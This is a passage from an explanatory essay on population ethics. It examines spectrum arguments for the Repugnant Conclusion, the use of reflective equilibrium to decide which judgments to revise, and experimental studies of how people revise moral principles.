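- If its lead in important goods is smaller than Δ and it has less trivial good, it is better only when the lead is large enough relative to the loss. The ratio of lead to loss has to exceed Δ/δ, where δ is a second threshold for trivial goods.

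Otherwise neither population is better. Suppose an excellent life has one unit of important good, a life barely worth living has one unit of trivial good and nothing else, Δ is a billion, and δ is a trillion. Ten billion excellent lives are then better than any number of lives barely worth living. One excellent life is better than 999 lives barely worth living, but neither better nor worse than 1,000 or more.

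So Nebel does not have to say that one excellent life outweighs any number of mediocre ones, but he cannot say that some number of mediocre lives would be better than one excellent life. He assumes that the value of adding people does not depend on who else exists. If 1,000 mediocre lives were better than one excellent life, repeating the exchange ten billion times would therefore make ten trillion mediocre lives better than ten billion excellent ones, which would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

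For the same reason, somewhere between excellent and mediocre lives there must be a level of quality such that no number of lives at the next, very slightly lower level would be better than even one life at that level. Nebel replies that it is vague where this happens, because it is vague when a life stops being excellent. He thinks the result is not much more incredible than the fact that, of two nearly identical lives, one is excellent and the other is not. He has since come to seriously doubt that incommensurability, in which none of the three usual relations holds, is possible. Without it, his view would become the claim that a single excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones.

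### "Almost better"

None of these answers explains why people misjudge the steps in the same direction. People hesitate or disagree when they compare Bach with Einstein, but they tend to favour P13 over P12. If P12 and P13 are really incommensurable, we would expect people to hesitate or disagree about them too.

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain this by treating incommensurability as a matter of degree. Reasonable people can weigh quality against numbers in different ways, and each way produces an admissible ranking of all the populations. One population is better than another if every admissible ranking places it higher, and almost better if nearly all of them do. People easily overlook the few rankings that disagree, and so mistake "almost better" for "better".

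"Almost better" is not transitive, as their recipe shows for the 24-step chain. Take 24 admissible rankings, each of which treats every step as an improvement except one, where quality drops in a way that no gain in numbers can make up for. This drop comes at a different step in each ranking. When it comes at the thirteenth step, the ranking from best to worst is P12, P11 and so on down to P0, then P24, P23 and so on down to P13.

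Then 23 of the 24 rankings, or 96 percent, support each step. But every ranking has a drop somewhere, so all 24 put P0 above P24. With each step away from P0, one fewer ranking puts the larger population above P0, while total welfare grows enormously.

| Population compared with P0 | Welfare | Total welfare, relative to P0 | Rankings that place it above P0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 96 | 2.9 times | 23 of 24 |
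| P6 | 76 | 554 times | 18 of 24 |
| P12 | 52 | 276,000 times | 12 of 24 |
| P18 | 28 | 108 million times | 6 of 24 |
| P24 | 4 | 11 billion times | 0 of 24 |

Cutting the chain into smaller steps makes each step look even better. With 79 steps and 79 rankings, each step has the support of 78 rankings, but no ranking places the last population above the first.

Someone who thinks the early steps are plainly improvements can confine the drops to part of the chain. Suppose there are only five rankings, each dropping at a different one of the five steps between welfare 60 and 40. Each of those five steps is then an improvement on four of the five rankings, and the other 19 steps are improvements without qualification. P0 is still better than P24.

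To show what a drop might be, Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine a series of ever larger populations. People in the first spend their lives listening to Bach, those in the next to Strauss, then Kenny G, then the local army band. Everyone agrees that music turns into muzak somewhere in the series and that no number of muzak listeners can make up for the loss, but people disagree about where the change happens.

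The weak point is that each ranking contains the kind of sharp break that made lexical views implausible. In the thirteenth ranking, no number of people at 48 is as good as P12 at 52. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that such a threshold is unavoidable if the rankings are transitive and complete. They need only claim that someone could reasonably adopt this ranking, not that anyone must, but a reader who finds every sharp break absurd will not accept any of the 24 rankings as admissible.

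### Why a false step might look true

Huemer asked whether a bias could produce the endpoint judgment, and we should ask the same about the step judgments. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has proposed an explanation for them, which he developed for the chains about pain. When two options are very similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people tend to ignore the small difference and decide by the large one. Welfare of 52 and welfare of 48 seem about the same, but one population is three times the size of the other, so people decide by size. The difference in welfare between P0 and P24 is too large to ignore, so people judge that pair differently.

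If someone judges the steps this way, they would find each one attractive whether or not it was an improvement. The errors would also add up. Ignoring a loss of 4 units once does little harm, but ignoring it 24 times means ignoring a fall from 100 to 4. Parfit gives a similar warning about the many acts whose effects seem too slight to matter but together overheat the atmosphere. He thinks we should distrust any argument that leads us to overlook such combined effects.

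The explanation applies only to people who ignore the small loss. Someone who notices that welfare falls by 8 percent while the population triples, and judges the exchange worthwhile, has not ignored it. The explanation may also count against the endpoint judgment, because someone who attends only to the most striking difference between P0 and P24 might neglect population size, just as they neglect welfare in the steps. The explanation is a good reason to repeat the step judgments more carefully, but it doesn't justify reversing them without doing so.

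One way to repeat the comparisons is to take several steps at once, comparing P0 directly with P6 and then with P12. If P1 is better than P0 because the extra lives outweigh the loss, then P6, with 554 times the total welfare of P0, should be a much clearer improvement, and P12 clearer still. If the steps are not quite improvements, confidence should fall as the jumps get longer. A person who becomes less sure as the advantage in total welfare grows probably found the small steps convincing because the losses were too small to notice. Anyone worried about judging huge numbers can start with ten people instead of ten billion, which gives P6 about 7,300 people.

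Another way to test a step is to describe what the lost units of welfare consist of. Losing "four points of welfare" sounds minor, but it sounds serious if it means that nobody has a close friend any more, even if people barely had close friends one step earlier. For this reason, the steps in Parfit's series of people who stop developing at younger ages are easier to doubt. But a defender of the steps can fairly reply that a vivid description might exaggerate a loss as easily as a number understates it.

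### Whether the chain is another paradox of the heap

Ten billion grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if it never does, we could remove grains one at a time until a single grain is left, and that grain would still be a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. Everybody agrees that the argument goes wrong, but not on how. If spectrum arguments are really sorites arguments, a person could reject them just as confidently without being able to say how they go wrong.

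Parfit denied the likeness in 1986. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, quotes his reason, which is that each step in a sorites argument is supposed to make no difference, while each step in the chain is supposed to make things better. Pummer finds this insufficient, because one can rewrite the chain so that it has the same form as the argument about the heap:

1. Some number of people at welfare 100 would be better than P0.
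2. If some number of people at one level would be better than P0, then some number at a slightly lower level would be better than P0.
3. So some number of people at welfare 4 would be better than P0.

The second premise works like the claim about removing a grain, and anyone who accepts the original steps and transitivity has to accept it.

The two arguments differ in form in other ways. The heap argument varies only the number of grains, whereas the chain varies both quality and numbers. The heap argument also stops being puzzling once we say that each removal leaves something less like a heap. The chain is already about what is "better", so the same move does not help. Pummer can construct a closer match, in which each pile of sand is flatter than the last but contains many more grains, and is supposedly more of a heap. But he doubts that anyone would find those steps compelling.

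He thinks the more important differences lie in what the arguments are about. Many sorites arguments permit a relaxed response that spectrum arguments do not. Whether a pile is a heap seems to consist only in how many grains it has and how they lie. Once we know that, nothing important depends on where we stop using the word "heap".

Chang gives a reason to think "better" is different from "bald". If it is indeterminate whether Herbert is bald, and we have to classify him as bald or not bald, we may as well toss a coin. Now suppose it is indeterminate whether P13 is better than P12, and a god has to create one of them. A coin toss would choose a world, but it wouldn't settle whether that world was better.

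Nebel defends the comparison with the heap. Ordinary morality often attaches great weight to vague matters, such as whether a patient's consent was informed and free. The total view, on which only total welfare matters, faces a similar problem. In a series of lives that each contain a nanosecond less pleasure than the one before, some life is worth living and the next is not. On the total view, any number of the first would then be better than none, but no number of the second would be.

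This is a good reply to anyone who thinks vagueness can never matter in ethics. But lives just above and just below the zero point have almost no value or disvalue, so it matters little which of them a person lives. At a cutoff of Nebel's kind, by contrast, no number of lives can outweigh a single life that is only very slightly better. The comparison with the heap shows that a series of attractive small steps can contain a mistake, but it gives little help in finding out whether this series does.

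### Rejecting a step without saying which

People who reject the conclusion often say that some step must be wrong but that they cannot tell which. This can be consistent, as it can be for an author who expects errors somewhere in a book. But the claim means different things under the theories in this section. A person might think that exactly one step fails without knowing which. They might instead think that it is vague where the failure comes. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that one could read their 24 rankings as 24 ways of making "better" precise. It would then be definitely true that some step fails, but not definitely true of any particular step that it fails. Or a person might agree with Parfit that every step falls slightly short of being an improvement, so there is no single false step to find.

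In all of these cases, declining to say where the chain fails only spares someone from defending one arbitrary location. If they accept transitivity and think that no number of lives at welfare 4 would be better than P0, they must still accept that somewhere in the chain there is a population and a slightly lower level of welfare such that no number of people at the lower level would be better than that population. They have to find this less incredible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

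They should at least be able to say what sort of loss would make a step false. Someone who thinks that deep relationships or real achievements disappear somewhere between 60 and 40 has a reason to expect a false step there, even if they cannot identify it. Someone who believes that welfare is only pleasure, and that pleasures differ only in amount, has no such reason, so their rejection rests entirely on their judgment about the endpoint.

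For any step judgment, then, it is worth asking:

- Did I weigh the small loss, or did I leave it out because it was small?
- What exactly do people lose at this step, and does the step still look like an improvement when I name it?
- If I take six or twelve steps at once, do I become more confident or less?
- Do I think the next option is better, or only that it is not worse?
- If it is not better as described, would a larger number make it better? If so, I can enlarge it, and the step stands.
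- Could a reasonable person weigh the two considerations differently and reject this step?
- If I reject some step without naming it, what kind of loss do I think no number could make up for?

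## Using reflective equilibrium to decide what to revise

Someone who has tested their judgments about the conclusion and the steps may have reasons to doubt both. The biases Huemer describes count against rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion, while Voorhoeve's explanation counts against the steps. Moral philosophers usually weigh such reasons using reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together, with both open to revision.

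### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea behind reflective equilibrium in the 1950s to explain how we justify rules of inference. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics to defend his theory of justice. Beisbart and Brun (2024) note in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Rawls also gave it its name.

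According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted people to start only from "considered" moral judgments, those we make when we are able to judge well, are in suitable circumstances and want to get the answer right. This excludes judgments we make when we are badly informed, frightened or upset, or when we stand to gain from the answer. He also set aside judgments we make hesitantly. Considered judgments can be about anything from a single case to a very abstract principle.

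In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match their initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred and Norman Daniels developed, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories outside ethics, such as those of psychology or personal identity. They may change their views greatly as a result.

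Some convictions still guide the process. Rawls was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and he expected any theory of justice to fit these judgments. He was much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and hoped that a theory would help him decide. He called the firm convictions "provisional fixed points". They are provisional because a strong enough argument could overturn them.

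### Working through the 24-step chain

The person first lists the 24 step judgments, transitivity and the endpoint judgment. They should also list any related judgments they hold, such as that an extra happy life makes the world better, or that adding people in torment is never better than adding happy people.

They then filter the list. Most of Rawls's filters make little difference, because nobody stands to gain if P24 is better than P0, and few people are frightened or angry when they compare the two. The confidence filter can matter more. Someone who hesitates over the last four steps could set those judgments aside, which would leave a consistent list. But the first 20 steps still imply that P20, with 3.5 × 10^19 people at welfare 20, is better than P0, and if they reject that too, they have the same problem four steps earlier.

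Next, they look for principles that fit the remaining judgments. The total view fits every step judgment but not the endpoint judgment. Ranking by average welfare does the reverse, but it conflicts with the judgment about people in torment, which is a good reason to reject it. On a third view, no number of lives below welfare 50 can make up for the loss of ten billion lives above it. This view fits the endpoint judgment and 23 of the step judgments.

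A narrow equilibrium does not settle the choice between the total view and the line at 50, since each requires giving up just one of the original 26 claims. The person therefore has to widen the inquiry. A line somewhere in the middle makes more sense if, for example, they have good reason to think friendship is a different kind of good from mild pleasure.

Daniels added that a background theory gives a principle extra support only if the theory rests on something other than the judgments that already support the principle. Suppose someone's friendships and bereavements have led them to believe that friendship is a different kind of good from pleasure. That belief can support their rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion. But if they adopted the belief only because it blocks the conclusion, they are merely restating their rejection.

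Transitivity is a reasonable provisional fixed point. We rely on it in many areas outside population ethics, and the arguments about money pumps and neutral lives also support it. The endpoint judgment is less suitable as a fixed point, because well-informed people disagree about it and several proposed biases might explain it. A person can keep that judgment without requiring every theory to fit it.

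So the method gives good reasons to reject some positions, but it may not settle the dispute between Huemer and Parfit. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach several equilibria, depending on where they start and how their reflection proceeds. Agreement between people is even harder to reach. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every member of a community is sure to reach an equilibrium, but found that members rarely converge on a small number of equilibria. Lasting disagreement is therefore not good evidence that one side has used the method carelessly.

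### A model that scores positions

Critics have long complained that talk of "fit" and "balance" is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, respond with a formal model. A person has a set of commitments, which are the claims they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model gives three scores to each combination of commitments and theory. Each score is 1 − x², where x measures how far the combination falls short:

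- **Account** measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the penalty, and each claim that the theory implies but the person does not accept adds 0.3. Dividing the total by the number of claims under discussion gives x.
- **Systematicity** measures how much the theory does with few principles. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of claims that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves.
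- **Faithfulness** measures how much the person has kept of their starting point. Here x is the number of initial commitments they have dropped or reversed, divided by the number of claims under discussion.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. Because the formula squares x, one small misfit lowers the score only a little, and each further misfit lowers it more than the one before.

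For a small invented example, suppose that eight claims are under discussion:

1. The first 12 steps are improvements.
2. P13 is better than P12.
3. The last 11 steps are improvements.
4. P24 is better than P0.
5. P24 with a million people in torment added is better than P0.
6. The population with more total welfare is always better.
7. Ten billion or more lives above 50 are better than any number of lives below 50.
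8. When all the lives in two populations are on the same side of 50, the population with more total welfare is better.

The person starts by accepting claims 1, 2 and 3 and denying 4 and 5. They have no view yet about the three principles, and they take transitivity for granted. Their starting commitments are inconsistent, because claims 1, 2 and 3 together imply claim 4.

They could accept the conclusion by adopting claim 6 as their theory. It implies claims 1 to 5, so they would have to reverse their judgments about 4 and 5. Or they could reject the conclusion by adopting claims 7 and 8, which imply all their initial judgments except claim 2. Either way, they then accept everything that follows from their theory.

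| | Accepting the conclusion | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgments given up | 2 | 1 |
| Number of principles | 1 | 2 |
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 1 − (1/8)² = 0.984 |
| Faithfulness | 1 − (2/8)² = 0.938 | 1 − (1/8)² = 0.984 |
| Overall, with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | **0.9938** | 0.9922 |
| Overall, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.9875 | **0.9922** |

The weights are in the same order as the scores. Moving a tenth of the total weight from systematicity to faithfulness changes the verdict from acceptance to refusal. Acceptance scores higher than refusal exactly when systematicity weighs more than three times as much as faithfulness. Under both sets of weights, the better of these two positions scores higher than any other combination of the eight claims.

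The verdict also depends on which claims are on the list. Suppose the person initially believes that enough extra people can always make up for a slight loss of quality. Claim 7 contradicts this and claim 6 implies it, so each position now requires giving up two initial judgments. Acceptance then beats refusal if systematicity has any weight.

The order in which the person makes changes can also affect the outcome. In the model, they choose the best theory for their current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeat until nothing changes. In the example, this procedure ends in refusal under both sets of weights, even though acceptance scores higher under the first. The total view scores poorly at the start because it contradicts two of the initial judgments. Once the person has brought their commitments into line with claims 7 and 8, the total view contradicts five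 of them, so the procedure won't choose it.

Beisbart and colleagues found that this is not typical. When they ran the procedure from 500 random starting points, 95 percent of the runs ended in a position with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights instead, 88 percent did. In one of their examples, two opposing theories are equally good, and a random choice determines which one the person adopts.

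They do not claim to know the right weights. Each person could choose their own, but then the method would give less specific advice and its results might seem arbitrary. The model also counts every commitment equally, although they say it would be easy to give firmer commitments more weight. We therefore cannot conclude from the example whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true. It does show that two people can start from the same judgments, reason without error and reach opposite verdicts, because one cares more about a simple theory and the other about keeping their convictions.

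### Whether to trust principles or judgments about cases

The model treats judgments about single cases and judgments about general principles the same way. Many philosophers think one kind deserves more trust, though they disagree about which.

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, objects to resolving conflicts between intuitions only by counting them and comparing how strong they feel. He thinks emotion, culture and evolution are most likely to distort intuitions about particular cases, such as whether it is wrong to kill a severely disabled newborn, and about moderately general rules, such as the rule against adultery. He thinks these influences are less likely to distort very abstract intuitions. Our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning, so evolution is unlikely to have biased us about whether the value of two lives equals the sum of their separate values.

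Abstract principles have a different weakness because we tend to judge them by the typical cases that come to mind. For example, it seems true that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins shoot at the same man and the first bullet kills him. The first shot caused his death, even though the second bullet would have killed him otherwise. People who hear this example usually give up the principle at once.

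Huemer therefore puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how our evaluations can fit together without saying that any particular thing is good or bad. His first example is the transitivity of "better than". When Rachels offers a counterexample, many people call it a paradox instead of giving up the principle. Huemer takes this as a sign that we can see why "better than" must be transitive and are not just generalizing from familiar cases.

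This is a good reason to trust transitivity, but it supports less of Huemer's population ethics than it may seem to. Another principle on his list is that adding something valuable to an outcome, without making anything in it worse, improves the outcome. This resembles the first step of his two-step argument, but people who are neutral about creating happy people can accept the principle and deny that an extra happy life is a valuable addition. Huemer's defence of formal intuitions does not settle that substantive question.

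*Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie, 2013) gives a reason to distrust general principles. Linguists call "Ducks lay eggs" a generic, a kind of sentence that can be true despite many exceptions, such as male ducks. "All ducks lay eggs" is false, but people often accept it, apparently because they judge it as if it were the generic.

In one experiment, researchers showed four-year-olds and adults eight imaginary animals called gorps, six of which had curly hair. In 21 percent of trials, the children agreed that "all of these gorps" had curly hair, but in 51 percent they agreed that "all gorps" did, even though they could see the two exceptions. The adults did not make this mistake. Lerner and Leslie suggest that adults may still make it when the task is harder, because generics are the mind's default way of generalizing.

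They argue that the same thing happens in ethics. Someone may accept "lying is always wrong" because "lying is wrong" is true as a generic. If so, our intuition that a universal principle is true is weak evidence that it has no exceptions, and we should not favour principles over cases by default.

The general premise behind spectrum arguments, that a large gain in numbers makes up for a slight loss of quality, could be true in the way that "ducks lay eggs" is true, as a generalization that allows exceptions. Parfit's version, which applies to any population, could then be false and still sound right.

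However, we cannot simply side with cases against principles here, because the step judgments are also about cases. Of the 26 inconsistent claims, 25 compare two particular populations, and transitivity is the only general principle. Someone who always trusts cases over principles should therefore give up transitivity, as Rachels does. Someone who follows Huemer and keeps transitivity still has to choose among the 25 comparisons. Neither policy gives us a reason to choose between the endpoint judgment and the steps.

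Lerner and Leslie's point can still help us assess a particular step. A person may believe that P13 is better than P12 only because they applied a rule about gains in numbers. If so, the step is no more secure than the rule, which may have exceptions. If they compared the two populations directly and would make the same judgment without the rule, doubts about the rule matter much less.

### Singer's objection that the method protects prejudice

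Peter Singer argued in 1974 that our particular moral judgments may all come from discarded religions, warped views about sex, or customs that helped groups survive in conditions that no longer exist. If so, he said, it would be better to ignore them and start again from principles as close as possible to self-evident. In 2005 he added evidence from psychology. People object to pushing someone off a footbridge to save five others, but not to diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors faced violence at close range for a very long time but never faced trolleys. In his view, this difference has no moral importance, so a theory should not have to fit both reactions.

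The best reply is that wide reflective equilibrium allows this kind of criticism. Singer's account of where our judgments come from is a background theory, so a person who finds it convincing has a reason, within the method, to give up the judgments it discredits. Beisbart and Brun go further and say that anyone who relies on intuitions needs a background theory about when they are reliable. They also point out that Singer calls some basic moral principles "rational intuitions", so he does not avoid intuitions altogether.

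Singer answers that a method able to absorb every criticism is close to empty. T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, concedes that this is largely correct, but points out that the method still forbids anyone to declare in advance that one class of judgments is justified and exempt from testing, or that another class does not count. Singer's proposal to start again from self-evident principles breaks this rule.

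In the case of the Repugnant Conclusion, this means that a person should not dismiss the endpoint judgment just because it is an intuition. They need evidence that a specific bias has distorted it, and the reply to Singer succeeds only if they act on such evidence when they find it. Someone who hears about the biases and changes nothing is protecting a prejudice in the way Singer describes.

### Kelly and McGrath's objection that coherence is not enough

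In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a different problem. Someone might calmly and confidently judge that we are morally required to kill people at random. This judgment passes Rawls's filters, which test only the conditions in which people judge. If this person then built a coherent set of principles around it, they would be in reflective equilibrium, but it is hard to believe that their view would be justified. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method should start only from judgments that are already reasonable.

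Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would instead abandon Rawls's filters and let every commitment in, because the method becomes stronger when people use it to test suspect commitments. Someone who holds the judgment about random killing would then have to test it against everything else they believe about harm, fairness and other people. Few people could keep it without giving up many of those other beliefs.

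Someone with strange enough beliefs could still keep it, so this reply is incomplete. A better reply drops the assumption that reaching an equilibrium is always enough to justify a view. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that the method requires more than a coherent position. Scanlon similarly says that we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium without accepting that their principles are justified. We can look for where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who had the better reasons there.

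Coherence can still count as evidence, as Huemer illustrates with six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them separately report the same licence plate, and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but a detective should believe the two who agree, because the chance of any two agreeing on a wrong number by luck is about one in 145 million. The agreement is strong evidence only because the witnesses did not confer and are more reliable than guesswork.

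The 24 step judgments agree closely with one another, but they may not be independent. If they all come from the same habit of attending to numbers and ignoring small losses, their agreement adds little support. People's judgments about the ends of different spectrum arguments may also share a source. In both cases, a person needs support from outside these judgments before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

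### Using the method badly

The clearest misuse of reflective equilibrium is to revise a theory only enough to remove a counterexample. In *Methodology*, DeGrazia and Millum discuss the principle that people act involuntarily if something external causes them to act. This wrongly implies that someone who accepts paid work as a tutor acts involuntarily. Adding an exception for people who want a tutoring job would fix this case but tell us almost nothing about others. It would be better to revise the principle so that people act involuntarily only if they do not endorse what causes them to act, since we can test this version on many new cases.

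The equivalent in population ethics is to say that extra good lives always make the world better except when this would lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone could instead claim that no number of lives without friendship can make up for the loss of friendship. We can test that claim, and might find it false, by applying it to arguments about pain or the length of a single life. For example, we can ask what it implies about whether a short life with friends is better than a very long one without them.

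This risks being unfair to precise theories, which are easier to refute than vague ones. The total view gives a definite ranking of any two populations, so its critics can quickly find rankings they dislike. A theory that appeals to "the best things in life" without saying what they are may seem to do better only because nobody can work out what it implies. Before comparing the two, a person should make the vague theory precise enough that counterexamples to it can be found too.

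People can also manipulate the process without noticing. They might list the endpoint judgment five times, once for each kind of drab life, while counting all 24 steps as one judgment. They might look for biases only in the judgments they want to give up, or decide how much simplicity matters after seeing which theory it favours. To guard against this, they can write down their judgments, and how firmly they hold each one, before working out what any theory implies. They can also repeat the process from the opposite starting point, provisionally accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and looking for the best reasons to give it up. Someone who ends up with whichever view they started with has learned that their reasons do not yet settle the matter, and should be less confident in either answer.

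## What people revise when their moral judgments conflict

Psychologists and economists have begun to record what people without philosophical training give up when a principle conflicts with their judgment about a case. People usually give up the principle, at least when it concerns how to share income or which populations are better.

### Principles about populations and income

In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) tested this in population ethics with 543 online participants. Participants said which of several general principles they endorsed, including two versions of utilitarianism, and judged specific cases. Each case described a society, and they chose whether to keep it or move to an alternative with a different number of people or different levels of happiness.

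If a participant's judgment contradicted a principle they had endorsed, they could revoke the principle, change the judgment or leave the conflict unresolved. Participants were significantly more likely to revoke the principle than to change the judgment, although some kept the principle and changed the judgment.

Fewer people endorsed either version of utilitarianism if they had judged the cases first, but the order of the tasks made no significant difference for the other principles. Someone who hears the last option of a spectrum argument before the steps might likewise be less likely to accept the steps, though nobody tested that here.

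Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, used a similar method with 2,295 British participants and real money. Each participant considered one principle for sharing income among ten strangers and could have it applied for them to a choice between two distributions. They then made eight such choices themselves, which the researchers had designed to clash with the principle. In a randomly chosen half of the sample, people whose choices did clash saw up to three of the conflicts and could change the principle, the choice, both or neither. The table gives the results for that half.

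| The principle prefers the distribution with | Endorsed at first | Endorsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A higher lowest income | 50% | 10% |
| A higher total income | 48% | 14% |
| Smaller income gaps, relative to the average | 28% | 5% |
| More for the poorest in a group, even if the total falls | 41% | 13% |
| More income moved from richer to poorer, with none lost | 54% | 35% |

These figures probably exaggerate how readily people abandon principles. Participants had up to three chances to drop a principle, and dropping it once was enough to be counted. Endorsing a principle also meant handing over the decision, so someone who still thought the principle mostly right could drop it because they preferred to choose for themselves.

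For every principle in the table except the last, participants dropped the principle more often than they changed the choice that broke it. The last principle did much better, so participants did not simply favour cases over principles.

In an earlier experiment, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck applied the same method to rules of rational choice, such as transitivity. Most people who broke a rule changed their choice and kept the rule. Andersson and colleagues report that at least 85 percent of participants still endorsed each of the 12 rules after seeing their conflicts. They suggest that such rules are less controversial because they protect people from problems such as money pumps and seldom conflict with one another. Principles for sharing income, by contrast, require trading one person's interests against another's.

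If people treat the 24-step chain the same way, most will keep transitivity and give up one of the comparisons between populations. The experiments don't show which one.

### A single counterexample

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied how long such a change lasts, using the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle, but most also think it wrong to kill one patient and use that patient's organs to save five.

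In the first experiment, 195 participants judged six short stories. The last story was the transplant case for one group and had no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember the rating and repeat it later. About six hours later, 67 of them rated the principle again.

Among those who returned, agreement was lower in the transplant group by 0.79 standard deviations at first and by 0.59 after the delay, which psychologists usually call medium to large effects. The apparent decline in the effect was not statistically reliable, but only 39 people in the transplant group returned, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

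A second experiment, with 117 participants in the final sample, included people who rated the principle only after the delay. If you picked one of these people at random who had read the transplant case and one who had not, the one who had not would give the higher rating about 67 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no difference). This suggests that people can revise a principle without anyone asking them about it at the time.

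It is less clear what participants revised. Horne and colleagues did not measure agreement before the stories, so they inferred the change from the difference between groups. They also acknowledge that "whatever means necessary" may not have made some people think of killing. Those people may have learned what the sentence implied without changing any moral belief. This fits Lerner and Leslie's suggestion that people often accept a universal principle when they believe only a generalization with exceptions.

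The Repugnant Conclusion could work as a counterexample in the same way, by making people doubt that a large gain in numbers always makes up for a slight loss of quality. But they could decide that it doesn't always do so and still think that P1 is better than P0.

### Judgments about large, less happy populations

Caviola and colleagues asked about populations closer to those in the chain, but did not ask participants to resolve a conflict. In one experiment, 213 people compared a civilization of 1,000 people at happiness 100, on a scale where 0 is neutral, with five larger ones. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely prefer the small civilization) to 7 (definitely prefer the large one). The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard.

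| Larger civilization | Total happiness, relative to the smaller | Average answer, first reaction | Average answer, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

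On average, participants accepted a drop in welfare from 100 to 90 in exchange for many more people but rejected a drop to 50. Raising the number of people at 50 from 100,000 to a billion hardly changed their answers. The comparison with a billion people is close to that between P0 and P12, where welfare falls to 52 and total welfare rises by a factor of 276,000. People who find the first steps of the chain attractive may reject the result halfway along, long before lives become barely worth living.

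The lowest happiness level was 50, so none of the civilizations was barely happy. Caviola and colleagues infer that people would also prefer the small civilization to an extremely large one at happiness 1. That is a reasonable guess given the answers at 50, but the study did not test it.

Reflection raised the answers by about half a point on average. The average answer for the civilization at 70 rose just past the midpoint of 4, but the averages for the civilizations at 50 stayed below it. So thinking harder made people more favourable to the larger total without making them accept anything like the Repugnant Conclusion. A few minutes of reflection under instruction is a weak test of what people would think after studying the arguments.

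According to the researchers, the effect occurs because people can compare averages by reading two numbers but have to multiply to compare totals. In a related experiment with happy populations, only 35 percent of participants calculated a civilization's total happiness correctly. If the total were easier to see than the average, people's first reactions might favour the total instead.

*Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (Allanson and Robson, 2024) gives some support to this idea. The researchers asked 115 British adults to divide a health budget between two groups. In 12 of the 22 rounds, one group would exist only if the participant chose to create it. The screen showed both the total and average health of the population. From people's choices, the researchers estimated that 63 percent were maximizing total welfare and 22 percent average welfare.

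The largest group, 39 percent, maximized the total and required no minimum level of health for new people. Applied without limit, that rule would favour a large enough population in poor health over a smaller one in excellent health, but nobody asked the participants about such a case, and they might well have rejected that conclusion. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that displaying the total caused their different results, but together they suggest that how researchers ask the question strongly affects whether the public seems to care more about totals or averages.

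### What else the answers might reflect

Some of the resistance to large populations may have nothing to do with the quality of lives. Another experiment by Caviola and colleagues compared civilizations that were equally happy and differed only in size. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. The researchers had told them to assume that overpopulation would not be a problem, yet several still mentioned overcrowding. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, reports that it is very hard to get people to consider only the value of a life to the person created, without thinking about parents and society.

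If someone dislikes the endpoint, P24, partly because it sounds crowded, that dislike is not evidence that lives at welfare 4 can't together be better than P0.

Misunderstanding the scale could have a similar effect. In the experiment with the five larger civilizations, the researchers excluded 159 people, about a quarter of those recruited, for misunderstanding what 0 meant. Of these, 96 thought that someone at 0 would be extremely unhappy. Including everyone did not change the pattern of results. But anyone who made the same mistake about the 24-step chain would imagine P24 as a world of misery, and would be right to reject such a world.

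### Why these results do not settle a spectrum argument

In the experiments on revision, participants face one or more cases that count against a general principle they have endorsed. In a spectrum argument, many judgments about cases conflict with one other judgment about a case. The finding that people trust cases more than principles therefore does not predict whether they would give up a step or the endpoint judgment. People who accept the steps only because of a general rule are perhaps an exception, since they might drop the rule when they see the conclusion.

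None of these researchers led participants through a spectrum argument step by step and then asked what they would revise. Temkin's lecture audiences came closer, since they judged both a typical step and a comparison of extremes, but his figures don't show which judgment they would give up.

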